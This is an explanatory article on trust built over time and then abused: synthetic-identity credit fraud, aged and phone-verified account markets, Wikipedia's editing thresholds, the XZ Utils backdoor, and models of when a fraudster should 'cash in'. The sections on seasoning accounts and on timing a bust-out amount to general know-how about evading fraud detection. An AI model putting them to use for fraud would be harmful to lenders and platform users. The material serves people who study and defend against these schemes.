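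The law also limits eCBSV to financial institutions and firms working for them, so a fraudster can still establish a synthetic identity with a phone company or a medical provider. It lets lenders check new applicants but not existing customers, so banks could not use the service to check identities already on their books in 2020. Experts suggested extending it to existing accounts, but SSA replied that the Privacy Act forbids it to disclose information without the person's prior consent.

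#### Take-up and cost

Far fewer lenders used eCBSV than SSA had expected. In November 2020 the agency projected 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks for the 2021 financial year. By the end of September 2023 it had 25 direct users, who made 76.8 million checks a year. Most were intermediaries, and GAO found that they submitted checks for about 946 financial institutions. Volume then fell by about a quarter, to 58 million checks in the 2024 financial year. The paper service has shrunk as well. SSA's *Consent-Based Social Security Number Verification Service (CBSV)*, a filing approved in March 2026, estimates 655,163 responses a year, down from about 2.6 million in the previous filing.

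Price was one reason. The law requires users to cover the service's whole cost, so SSA charged each user more when few signed up. A company making seven million checks a year would have paid $276,500 under the 2019 schedule and $4.5 million under the one from July 2023. After that increase, some users cancelled or bought smaller allowances, so the agency had to spread its costs over fewer checks. Several companies told GAO that they now used the service mainly for riskier customers or products. One said that alternatives such as credit reports cost about half as much. But credit reports are a weaker check against synthetic identities, because they may contain only what the fraudster has told other lenders.

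In March 2025, SSA announced that it would cut the fees by about 25%, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Under its *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025), the same seven million checks cost about $3.2 million a year, and the cheapest subscription costs $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks. By then the service had cost $66.3 million, of which SSA had yet to recover $25.5 million. SSA projected 68 million checks a year and expected to break even in the 2027 financial year.

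#### What a "no" means

The other common complaint was that lenders couldn't tell what a "no" from SSA meant. It might mean fraud, but it could also mean a typing error, a nickname or a married name that the applicant had never reported to SSA. Ten of the 16 companies that GAO interviewed said this limited the service's usefulness. SSA at first declined to give more detail because it feared that fraudsters could learn how its software allows for spelling mistakes and then obtain a match with false information.

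The agency changed its position on 31 May 2025. According to SSA's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*, when it answers "no" it now also tells the lender whether the name, number or birth date failed to match. The lender may not pass that explanation on to the applicant. That restriction makes it harder for a fraudster to correct one detail at a time, but it also stops the lender from telling an honest applicant what to correct.

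SSA OIG's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), an audit of SSA's other matching systems by the agency's inspector general, suggests that false refusals are a real possibility. It examined 30 records that the systems had failed to match and found that better rules could have matched all 30. In one illustration, a system rejects a death report because the report spells "Ginnie" as "Jinnie". The auditors chose the 30 records deliberately and did not examine eCBSV, so the audit gives no error rate for lenders' checks.

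The case for eCBSV is strong in principle, because it checks identities against a record that the fraudster did not create, but nobody has published a measurement of how much synthetic-identity fraud it prevents. GAO found in 2024 that SSA had no performance goals for the service's use or benefit, and that officials saw recovering its cost as their main goal. Outsiders are now unlikely to publish a measurement, because the 2025 agreement forbids users to publish any analysis of the results.

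### Documents and faces

A lender can also ask for a photograph of a driving licence or passport and a picture or video of the applicant's face. Software then checks the document for signs of forgery and compares the face on it with the applicant's. *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and found that biometric recognition, especially of faces, was the only method the papers used to establish identity at login. The papers then used separate methods to look for faked images.

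The comparison shows whether the applicant resembles the person in the document. This makes it harder for a thief to use a living person's passport, because the faces differ. But Sam is invented, so his maker can put any face on a forged licence, and the comparison will succeed because the maker supplies both pictures. A face check therefore helps against synthetic identities only if the lender can also detect forged documents.

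Das and colleagues divide attacks on these systems by where the false image enters. In a presentation attack, someone puts a forged document, or a screen showing one, in front of the camera. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a manipulated image directly into the system. Software can often detect a photographed screen by its moiré pattern, a ripple that appears when a camera records a display. An injected image may lack such traces because it need not have passed through a camera, so lenders have to check how an image reached them as well as what it looks like.

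Generated images and video weaken both halves of the check. Publicly available detectors already miss many computer-generated identity cards. Zhang and colleagues note that criminals have also used deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of people, to pass live video identity checks.

Lenders can avoid this contest between forgers and detectors by checking the electronic chip in a modern passport. The chip holds data that an electronic reader can authenticate cryptographically, so even a perfect picture of the passport would not pass. But the lender needs suitable equipment, so the check cannot be used for many remote applications. Das and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to relay the signal from another person's genuine chip.

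Digital driving licences could make such checks more common. According to Lessard and colleagues, US banking regulators and FinCEN confirmed in September 2026 that banks may accept state-issued mobile licences as proof of identity. If an applicant has only a plastic card, a lender can sometimes check its details against the issuing state's records. As with eCBSV, the lender gains most by checking with the issuer, because a forger can copy a licence's appearance but not the state's record of issuing it.

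### Accounts already in the portfolio

Lenders run most of these checks when someone applies. Sleeper accounts have already passed them or were opened before the checks existed, and they now look like good customers in the bank's own records. TransUnion found that lenders had written off, on average, less than 30% of likely synthetic accounts, so a lender that relied on defaults to find them would have missed most of them.

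Lenders can't rely on a good credit score to rule out a synthetic identity. Equifax's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Trends in the Automotive Industry* (2026) looks at car loans to "super-prime" borrowers, the people with the best credit scores, and uses Equifax's own model to estimate each borrower's risk of being synthetic. Accounts at least 90 days overdue made up 0.3% of the low-risk group and 7.9% of the high-risk group, about 26 times the rate. Borrowers with overdue accounts in the high-risk group also owed an average of $4,400 more than those in the low-risk group.

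Equifax sells the model, so it has an interest in the result, but the difference is large. Still, a lender can't act on the score alone, because about 921 of every 1,000 super-prime accounts with a high synthetic score were not seriously overdue. Some of these presumably belong to patient fraudsters and others to honest people whose scores are wrong, and a lender can't distinguish the two groups by their repayment records.

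Lenders watch for signs that a bust-out may be coming. They commonly build a profile of a customer's normal behaviour and react to departures from it. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that suspend access after an anomaly and ask for further proof of identity. This approach is well suited to account takeover, in which someone new gains control of an account and behaves differently. But with a synthetic identity, the same person has controlled the account all along and the normal behaviour is part of the deception, so the first clear departure may be the bust-out itself.

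Other signs can appear slightly earlier:

- **New links.** A fraud confirmed elsewhere may share a phone number or address with an account that has behaved perfectly, or a card may acquire authorised users who have no evident connection to its holder.
- **Payments that haven't cleared.** A large payment from an unfamiliar bank account, followed at once by new spending up to the limit, matches the trick that lets a fraudster use the same credit twice.
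- **Several loans at once.** Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* describes what Equifax calls "clean fraud", in which a seemingly legitimate identity takes loans from several lenders on the same day. Each lender sees a good score and none sees the other loans, so only a shared and very fast record would expose it.
- **Disputes over bad debts.** False claims of identity theft that aim to clear a default from a credit file are known as "credit washing". The lender has four days to respond before the bureau must remove the entry.

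A dispute of this kind follows one bust-out and may precede the next. In October 2026, TransUnion launched separate risk scores for synthetic identities and credit washing. *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the scores are also meant to help lenders explain adverse decisions under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The need to explain decisions constrains every method in this field, since a lender may have to give a refused customer a better reason than an unusual position in a graph.

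The industry has begun to treat identity as something that needs continual checking. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* describes synthetic-identity fraud, which lenders once saw as a problem with applications, as a problem of trust across the whole customer relationship. TransUnion attributes 81% of suspected digital fraud worldwide in the first half of 2026 to activity involving existing customers, according to EconoTimes' *TransUnion Says 81% of Suspected Digital Fraud Involved Existing Customer Interactions* (2026). That figure covers all digital fraud, so it supports monitoring in general but does not show how many of those customers were invented.

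### Why the losses are hard to count

Banks often record a synthetic identity's default as ordinary bad debt. This makes fraud statistics too low and mislabels the data banks use to train their next models.

Imagine a bank with 100 synthetic accounts, of which 30 have defaulted and 70 are still paying. Staff recognise 5 of the 30 as synthetic, record the other 25 as ordinary defaults, and count the 70 as good customers. A fraud model trained on this data learns from 5 correctly labelled examples and 95 that are wrongly labelled as not fraudulent. If the bank tests the model against the same labels, a model that finds only those 5 will appear to catch every fraud, when it has caught one in twenty. The 25 mislabelled defaults may also make honest borrowers with similar files look riskier than they are.

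Published loss estimates share this problem and also measure different things. Auriemma Group estimated that synthetic-identity fraud cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, or 20% of their credit losses that year. At about $15,000 a case, that would mean roughly 400,000 defaulting accounts.

TransUnion's newer figures measure "exposure", which Lessard and colleagues explain is the outstanding balance on consumer accounts that TransUnion's model flags as synthetic. ABA Banking Journal's *Report finds lenders increasingly targeted by fake identity scams* (2024) lists these accounts as car loans, bank credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. In TransUnion (2023), car loans made up $1.8 billion of the nearly $3 billion total. The newest figure, also reported in Pogorelec's *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (2026), is for the end of June 2026.

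| Figure | Period | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 2016 | Auriemma Group | Estimated losses to US lenders over the year |
| $20 billion | 2020 | An industry study cited by the Boston Fed | Estimated losses over the year |
| $182 million | 2021 | FinCEN, from about 3,000 reports by financial institutions | Activity that institutions recognised as possible synthetic-identity fraud |
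| Nearly $3 billion | 2023 | TransUnion | Balances on accounts its model flagged |
| $3.2 billion | Mid-2024 | TransUnion, in ABA Banking Journal | The same |
| $3.3 billion | End of 2024 | TransUnion, in FF News | The same |
| $2.4 billion | End of June 2026 | TransUnion | The same |

Losses build up over a year, whereas exposure is the amount outstanding on a particular day. TransUnion's total includes balances that sleeper accounts may continue to repay, and it may include debts of real people whom the model has wrongly flagged. According to TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026), the estimates cover only the credit categories it measured, and the true exposure may be larger.

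For these reasons, the difference between $6 billion in 2016 and $2.4 billion in 2026 is not evidence that the fraud has declined. TransUnion's series is a better guide to the trend, and it fell by about 27% between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Lenders may have become better at rejecting synthetic identities. Alternatively, many of those identities may have already busted out, so that their debts moved from current balances to write-offs, or lenders or the model may have changed in some other way.

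The largest estimates are hard to reconcile with these balances. The Miami Herald article cites industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion in annual losses alongside TransUnion's figure of $3.3 billion in balances. To lose $20 billion a year on $3.3 billion in balances, fraudsters would have to run up and abandon the entire amount about six times a year, yet they typically spend months or years building an account's credit history. Either TransUnion's model and categories miss most of the fraud, or the larger estimates include many losses that don't come from lending to synthetic identities.

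Data from individual lenders avoids some of these difficulties. The AI company Coalesce estimated that synthetic identities account for less than 1% of loans but slightly more than 20% of losses, with an average loss 4.6 times that of a typical bad debt. These figures imply that about one in twenty defaulting loans went to a synthetic identity. The share of losses is close to Auriemma's 20%, which gives that estimate some support. However, Coalesce's data came from smaller institutions that may not represent the industry, and the company also had to decide which defaulters were synthetic.

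## Aged and farmed accounts on online platforms

Platforms that lend no money also give older or better-behaved accounts more freedom. In 2013, Twitter disabled new accounts on weak, early signs of misbehaviour but required much stronger evidence to disable old ones, to avoid hurting established users. Only accounts that are old enough and have made enough edits can change Wikipedia's most disputed pages. Shoppers on online marketplaces prefer sellers with hundreds of good ratings. These advantages make an old account worth more than a new one, and some people produce old accounts to sell.

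### From registration to resale

Merchants register accounts in bulk, leave them alone or use them like ordinary accounts for a while, and then sell them. The waiting period is a form of seasoning, but unlike in credit fraud, the seller does this work for the buyer. Sam's maker had to build Sam's record before cashing it in, whereas someone who buys an aged account can start abusing it the same day.

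For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. Accounts cost 1 to 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day because most of them kept accounts in stock. The median account was 31 days old at purchase, but one merchant's accounts were typically 323 days old. Merchants advertised "pre-aged" accounts with unique biographies as a better product.

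Twitter's filters looked for abuse such as spam links, and these sleeper accounts had not yet committed any. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. The rate depended heavily on how carefully the merchant had hidden the connections between accounts. It was 57% for small sellers on the freelance site Fiverr and 5% for merchants with their own web shops.

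The researchers therefore looked at how the accounts were registered. Merchants used software for this, which left patterns in the names, the speed of form-filling and the steps that normally follow sign-up. A classifier built on these patterns found several million suspect accounts, including 95% of those the team had bought, with very few false alarms. During active months, the 27 merchants had registered 10–20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

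After Twitter suspended the accounts that the classifier identified, the researchers bought more from the merchants. Of 14,067 new purchases, 90% were suspended by the time they arrived. Two weeks later, this was true of 54% of 6,879 purchases, and prices had hardly changed. Linkage had worked well against existing stock because merchants cannot change how an account was registered, however long it has aged. They could still register new accounts differently, and the researchers warned that their classifier was not designed to withstand that.

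The trade now covers most kinds of account. The security company DomainTools found more than 100 new sites offering aged or verified accounts in one month (*Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024*, 2025). The number of sites is a poor guide to sales, because a network of 128 nearly identical ones may have existed only to raise other sites' search rankings. The company's later survey, *SecuritySnack* (2026), found a shop advertising new Twitter accounts at $9 and old ones at $20. Some shops also listed accounts for AI assistants.

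Some aged accounts for sale were stolen rather than farmed. DomainTools treats the sale of old Reddit accounts with high "karma", the site's score for well-received posts, as near-certain evidence of theft, because karma takes years of real participation to build. That may be too strong, since a patient farmer could also earn it, although stealing an account is quicker.

### The price of a phone check

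Many platforms make new users enter a code sent by text message, because phone numbers are harder to obtain in bulk than email addresses. In the 2013 study, merchants advertised Facebook accounts that had not passed a phone check for 10 cents and accounts that had passed one for 45 cents to $1.50.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) investigated how merchants got past phone verification. Over ten months, the team bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and obtained a random sample of 300,000 from Google. The team's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), give prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 purchased accounts within a month.

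Partway through the study, the price of these accounts fell by 30–40%. Merchants had found free internet phone numbers and reused each one, which made verification very cheap. In January Google blocked some of these numbers and restricted others to a single account, and the price returned to its earlier level. The team concluded that a platform can watch the black-market price of its accounts for early warning that a defence is failing.

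Limits on reuse matter because a merchant can spread the cost of one phone number over several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models this with the prices from 2014, when a SIM card cost as little as 14 cents in bulk. An honest person who needs one account would pay about 14.6 cents, including an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, the puzzle sites use to block bots. A merchant who uses the same SIM card for five accounts would pay about 3.4 cents for each. In the original data, 58% of the abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a phone number.

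Google still limits how many accounts people can create with one phone number. Google's *Verify your account* tells users that a number may have been "used too many times" but doesn't give the limit. A merchant has to find it by trial and error and may lose accounts in the process. Honest users can also reach the limit, and Google advises them to try a friend's or relative's number. This solves their immediate problem but links their account to someone else's.

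The best source for current prices is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge to verify an account by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind it, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and used four at a time to calculate prices. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia.

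The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules, and argues that regulating SIM cards could discourage abuse. But buyers can often use accounts from cheaper countries. Most readers won't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. On WhatsApp and Telegram, where the phone number can reveal the country, account prices rose by an average of 15% and 12% respectively in the month before 61 national elections. The team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. A national rule should therefore discourage more abuse on platforms where users can see which country an account comes from.

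Advertised prices can also understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Platforms have learned to block cheap virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

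### Buying an audience

An account with followers costs far more than a newly verified one. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The sellers asked more than $64 million in total.

| What the buyer gets | Price per account or verification | Source |
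|---|---|---|
| A Twitter account, 2012–13 | 4 cents (median) | Thomas, McCoy and colleagues |
| A phone-verified Google account | 8.5 to 50 cents | Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues |
| One American text-message verification, 2024–25 | 26 cents (average) | University of Cambridge |
| A Twitter account in one shop, 2026 | $9 new, $20 old | DomainTools |
| An Instagram account, 2024 | $298 (median asking price) | Beluri and colleagues |
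| A YouTube channel, 2024 | $759 (median asking price) | Beluri and colleagues |

These figures come from different years and markets, and asking prices may be higher than what buyers pay. Still, a channel listed for hundreds of dollars must offer something that a 26-cent verification does not, and for many buyers that is probably an audience.

In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) monitored 4,641 YouTube channels listed on the marketplace Fameswap. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 1,024 of them took on a new identity with no visible connection to the old one. For example, a channel about entertaining facts became a political news channel. Of the repurposed channels, 53% later posted material in categories that YouTube's policies regulate, such as politics, health, cryptocurrency or gambling. These channels did not necessarily all break the rules, and the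 researchers did not check whether their claims were true.

The repurposed channels gained subscribers on average after the change, and YouTube removed them no more often than other channels on the same marketplace. About 85% of each group was still online after 200 days. The practice also occurs outside open marketplaces. In a separate sample of 1.4 million channels, about 0.25% changed identity in roughly three months.

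Beluri and colleagues checked 11,457 advertised accounts on five platforms and found that about 20% had gone offline, from 5% on YouTube to 48% on TikTok. They counted every disappearance as a success for the platform. Some owners may have closed or renamed their accounts, so the true enforcement rate was probably lower.

Platforms could do better by checking accounts for sudden changes instead of relying on their age. YouTube gives each channel a permanent identifier, so it can connect a channel's new name to its old one even when viewers cannot. Cuevas and colleagues found that sold channels typically changed their handle, title and description over about 36 hours, a pattern that an automated alarm could detect. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) suggests a similar test for an account that spends six years on a quiet hobby and then six weeks on coordinated political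 messages. Neither paper tested such an alarm. It would miss a buyer who changed the account slowly, and it might flag an honest owner who took up a new subject.

### Wikipedia's public thresholds

Wikipedia publishes the exact record an account needs to gain more editing rights. Its request for comment *Extended confirmed definition* (2025) sets out the rules on the English edition as of May 2025. An account became autoconfirmed after four days and 10 edits, which let its owner create articles and edit about 64,800 semi-protected pages. After 30 days and 500 edits, it became extended confirmed, which let its owner edit about 11,400 more, including pages on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

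People game Wikipedia's extended-confirmed level by making hundreds of trivial edits, sometimes with software, and waiting out the required month. Many are banned editors who have returned under a new name. More than a third of accounts that made 500 edits in their first month ended up blocked, compared with about 13% of all extended-confirmed accounts. The typical editor took about a year to reach the same level. Reaching it unusually fast is therefore a useful warning sign, but Wikipedia could not block everyone who did so, because nearly two-thirds of these accounts had not ended up blocked.

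The discussion concerned a proposal to raise the waiting period to 90 days. Supporters argued that this would barely affect honest editors, since only about a tenth of accounts in good standing qualified that quickly. Opponents replied that anyone willing to make 500 edits and wait a month would wait three. They also pointed out that Wikipedia normally deletes records of editors' internet addresses after 90 days. Investigators use those addresses to connect a new account to a banned one, so with a longer wait, the evidence could be gone before the account did anything wrong. A supporter answered that investigators often need to connect accounts that are active at the same time, which the deletion would not prevent.

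Both sides were predicting how cheats would react without a trial to cite. One editor suggested trying a 60-day threshold for six months, which could have produced some evidence. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reported the close of another discussion about both thresholds on 4 August 2026.

Wikipedia can also revoke a privilege that someone has gamed. In a case recorded in *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment*, the site's arbitrators revoked an editor's extended-confirmed status and allowed an administrator to restore it after 500 "substantive" edits. The automatic threshold was also 500 edits, but now a person had to judge their quality. Reviewing every new account this way would be too much work, so Wikipedia relies on the automatic count unless someone appears to have abused it.

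The site also sets stricter requirements where the stakes are higher. Wikipedia's protection policy reserves the 500-edit requirement mainly for pages where the lower requirement has failed, so most articles remain open to newcomers. On some pages, a reviewer has to approve a newcomer's edit before most readers see it. The reviewer judges the edit and doesn't have to guess the editor's intentions. However, confirmed accounts are exempt from this review, so a vandal can avoid it by waiting a few days.

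### Ratings earned on cheap goods

Marketplace ratings allow something close to a bust-out. A dishonest seller delivers cheap goods promptly, collects good ratings, then lists expensive goods, takes the money and sends nothing. Buyers see an excellent record and may not notice that the seller earned it on cheap goods.

A simple rating counts the sale of a phone case and a laptop equally, so a fraudster builds a record with whatever costs least. Suppose a seller delivers 200 phone cases at $3 each, receives 200 good ratings, and then takes payment for 40 laptops at $900 each. The rating is still 100% because no laptop buyer has had time to complain. But the seller has shown honesty over only $600 of trade and now holds $36,000 of other people's money.

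Sellers could get ratings even more cheaply. The economists Jennifer Brown and John Morgan described in 2006 how eBay users traded nearly worthless items for a few cents to collect feedback. In a 2010 study of eBay sellers' histories, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that sellers received more negative feedback than usual just before they left the site. A final round of fraud would produce this pattern, but so might an honest business that was failing and shipped late.

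A marketplace can reduce the loss by limiting how much a seller with a short record can sell, or by holding the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. eBay has used both methods with new sellers. Escrow works even if the marketplace has misjudged the seller, because the seller cannot take the money and disappear. The account trade also relies on escrow, which Fameswap offers alongside dispute resolution and seller reviews. Buyers of accounts risk being cheated too. In the 2013 Twitter study, eight of the merchants tried to sell the researchers duplicate accounts, and one offered the same 1,000 accounts three times.

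### XZ Utils

A contributor called Jia Tan earned trust in the XZ Utils project through more than two years of real work. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it largely alone before Jia Tan took over much of the job, as the project's public messages and code history show.

1. **Useful work.** Jia Tan sent a first small patch in October 2021 and continued with fixes and improvements that the project could use.
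2. **Pressure on the maintainer.** In spring 2022, other names on the mailing list complained about slow progress and urged Collin to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that health problems had limited his work on what was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role.
3. **Maintainer rights.** By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code directly to the project. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time.
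4. **The insertion.** In February 2024, Jia Tan added files that appeared to be test data but contained hidden malicious code. The release archive for version 5.6.0 also included an altered script that extracted the code when someone built the software. A second affected version, 5.6.1, followed in March.
5. **The intended effect.** On some Linux systems, the program that handles secure remote logins loads part of XZ Utils. The hidden code changed that program so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine.

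Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while testing the performance of a database. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of computing power and that logins took about half a second longer than before. He traced these problems, and an odd error he remembered from an earlier test, to XZ Utils. He published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release. The compromised versions had mainly reached test and fast-moving editions of Linux, whose publishers quickly withdrew them.

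Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether one person or several used the name. The people who pressed for a new maintainer had little visible history elsewhere, so many observers suspect they were part of the same operation. If so, the attacker manufactured the vouching as well as Jia Tan's track record. Checking for links between the accounts might have raised suspicion earlier, but newcomers with no history are common in volunteer projects.

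Jia Tan's record was mostly accurate and much of the work was useful, so a reviewer who examined it closely would have found good reasons to trust the contributor. The more cautious Linux distributions were slower to release the new version, which limited the damage by giving someone time to find the problem before most important servers installed that version. Freund found the problem by examining what the software did, without having to judge who had written it. A routine automated comparison of the release archive with the project's public code could have raised the alarm sooner, no matter whose name was on the release, because the altered script was only in the archive.

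## When a good record is evidence, and when it is not

An honest volunteer could have written every useful patch that Jia Tan sent to XZ Utils, so that record is weak evidence of whether its author was honest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds that an account holder is honest by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an honest holder would have acted this way divided by the chance that an impostor would have. A good act therefore raises trust only if honest holders are more likely than impostors to perform it.

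### What each good act adds

Suppose fraudsters hold 1% of a lender's accounts, so the odds that a given customer is honest are 99 to 1. Honest customers pay on time in 98% of months. If fraudsters were careless and paid on time in only 90%, each on-time payment would multiply the odds of honesty by about 1.09. Two years of on-time monthly payments would multiply the odds by almost 8 and cut the chance of fraud from 1% to 0.13%.

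Honest people sometimes lose jobs or forget bills, but Sam's maker has every reason to pay each month to protect an investment in a false identity. If fraudsters never miss a payment, the ratio drops to 0.98, and two years of perfect payments slightly raise the chance of fraud, to 1.6%. That increase is too small to justify refusing a customer, but the lender has no reason to feel reassured by the record.

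Later good acts add almost nothing to the evidence from earlier ones, because an impostor decides once to behave well and then carries out that decision a thousand times, perhaps with software. If every honest holder would produce such a record and half of all impostors have the patience to copy it, the whole record doubles the odds of honesty, whether it contains a hundred acts or a thousand. Treating the acts as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. With a ratio of only 1.01 for each act, a thousand acts would multiply the odds by about 21,000.

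A good act is stronger evidence of honesty when a cheat would have to give something up to perform it. A marketplace seller gives up almost nothing by delivering a phone case, but delivering a laptop that the buyer has already paid for means giving up a sum that many cheats would have kept. A malicious user gives up very little by asking an AI assistant a thousand harmless questions, so those questions alone are weak evidence about the next one.

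### Who asks for the privilege

A company also has to consider which customers apply for a privilege. Suppose an AI company has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile, and offers a privilege that every hostile user wants and 2% of honest users need for their work. It will receive 1,000 hostile applications and 1,980 honest ones, so about 34% of applicants will be hostile, although only 1% of accounts are. If both groups have equally clean records, checking those records won't change that percentage.

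The result depends on how much each group wants the privilege. If 20% of honest users applied, or if only a tenth of the hostile ones did, the hostile share would be about 5%. On Wikipedia, editors who rushed to extended-confirmed status were much more likely to end up blocked than others who held it, which suggests that the effect is real.

### When cashing in pays

A patient fraudster has to decide when to stop behaving well. Let L(T) be the amount the account can take after T months, c the monthly cost of keeping it going, h the monthly chance of detection and r the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less the fraudster values money that arrives later. If detection ends the scheme with no further penalty, the average payoff, in today's money, is

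V(T) = e^(−(r+h)T) L(T) − c(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r+h).

The first part is the amount taken, reduced for the delay and for the chance that the lender closes the account first. The other part is the upkeep, which the fraudster pays only while the account survives. To find the best moment, differentiate V(T) and set the result to zero:

L′(T) = (r+h)L(T) + c.

The left side is what another month of waiting would add to the limit, and the right side is what that month would cost in delay, risk and upkeep. Early on, the limit rises quickly and little is at risk, so waiting is worthwhile. Later, the limit rises more slowly and a much larger sum is at risk.

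In this illustration, the limit is L(T) = 20,000(1 − e^(−T/12)), which rises towards $20,000 and gains less each month. Upkeep is $50 a month and r+h is 0.03. The best time to cash in is then at about 15 months, when another month would add about $478 to the limit but cost $428 in delay and risk and $50 in upkeep. The average payoff is about $8,500. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all the numbers are invented.

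| Illustrative case | Best time to cash in | Limit at that time | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 months | $14,300 | $8,500 |
| Upkeep doubled to $100 a month | 14 months | $13,800 | $7,900 |
| r+h doubled to 0.06 | 10 months | $11,300 | $5,800 |
| Limit rises half as fast | 19 months | $10,900 | $5,500 |
| Maximum limit cut to $2,000 | 9 months | $1,030 | $410 |

Doubling the upkeep makes little difference, because $50 a month is small compared with the prize. Doubling r+h has a larger effect, but a lender controls only h, the monthly chance of detection. If r is 0.01, the lender would have to raise h from 2% to 5% to double the sum, and the fraudster would respond by striking five months sooner.

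The lower maximum has by far the largest effect. The limit falls tenfold, but the payoff falls about twentyfold because the fraudster still spends about $380 on upkeep, nearly half of what the account would otherwise bring in. With a maximum below $600, the limit would never rise fast enough to cover the upkeep, and the scheme would not be worth starting. The $2,000 maximum also restricts honest customers who want to borrow more.

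Some sites, such as Wikipedia, grant privileges all at once after a fixed wait. A cheat then gains nothing by waiting longer, so they should strike as soon as they qualify. With r+h at 0.03, extending the wait from one month to three lowers the value of the prize by only 6% and adds two months of upkeep. That supports the Wikipedia editors who argued that anyone willing to wait one month would wait three. Their argument would not hold for a much more impatient cheat, or on a site that detects sleeper accounts much faster.

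#### Waiting for an occasion

A fraudster can bust out on any day, but other attackers need a particular opportunity. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code, even though using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to secret ways into a rival's computers in *Timing of cyber conflict*. In the model, the attacker knows what is at stake today and how often larger stakes occur, but not when they will next occur.

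When an attacker should use a resource depends on its chance of surviving a year of use, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, and its chance of surviving a year without use, which they call persistence. In their example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If an unused resource has only a 10% chance of lasting the year, the attacker should use it at once, whatever the roll. If it is certain to last unused, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher.

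When the stakes never change, as for a criminal with stolen card details, the best policy is to use the resource immediately and for as long as possible. When the stakes are occasionally very large, it is better to wait. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by changing the payoffs for the six faces of a die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With 80% persistence, this raises the threshold given by their formula from a roll of 3 to a roll of 4.

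An account that has been quiet for years may belong to someone who is still waiting for a good enough opportunity to misuse it. Better detection of sleeper accounts makes them less likely to remain usable, which pushes their owners to act sooner and for a smaller gain.

### Honesty at low stakes

In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) considered how someone decides whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend, or an enemy who gains by misleading them. He assumed that only actions can show reliability. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while. The theory explains how long-term relationships can work without binding contracts, and when someone gains by exploiting a reputation they have built.

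Suppose that 20 of 100 advisers are enemies. On a trivial question all 20 tell the truth, because a lie would gain them little and expose them, so the share of enemies among the truthful advisers stays at 20%. On a more important question, half of the enemies decide to lie. The 90 advisers who told the truth now include 10 enemies, or 11%. The person taking the advice has good reason to trust those 90 more, but only because ten lies did some damage. A newcomer therefore earns little trust through small favours, even sincere ones, and cannot prove more until somebody takes a risk.

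Raising the stakes in steps limits that risk. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analysed a repeated exchange in which either the sender or the receiver of information controls how much is at stake. In the equilibria they studied, the stakes rise over time if the possible conflict of interest is large. At each step, an impatient cheat may take a small sum and be exposed. A patient cheat can wait for the final step, especially if the timetable is public and that step is much larger than the rest.

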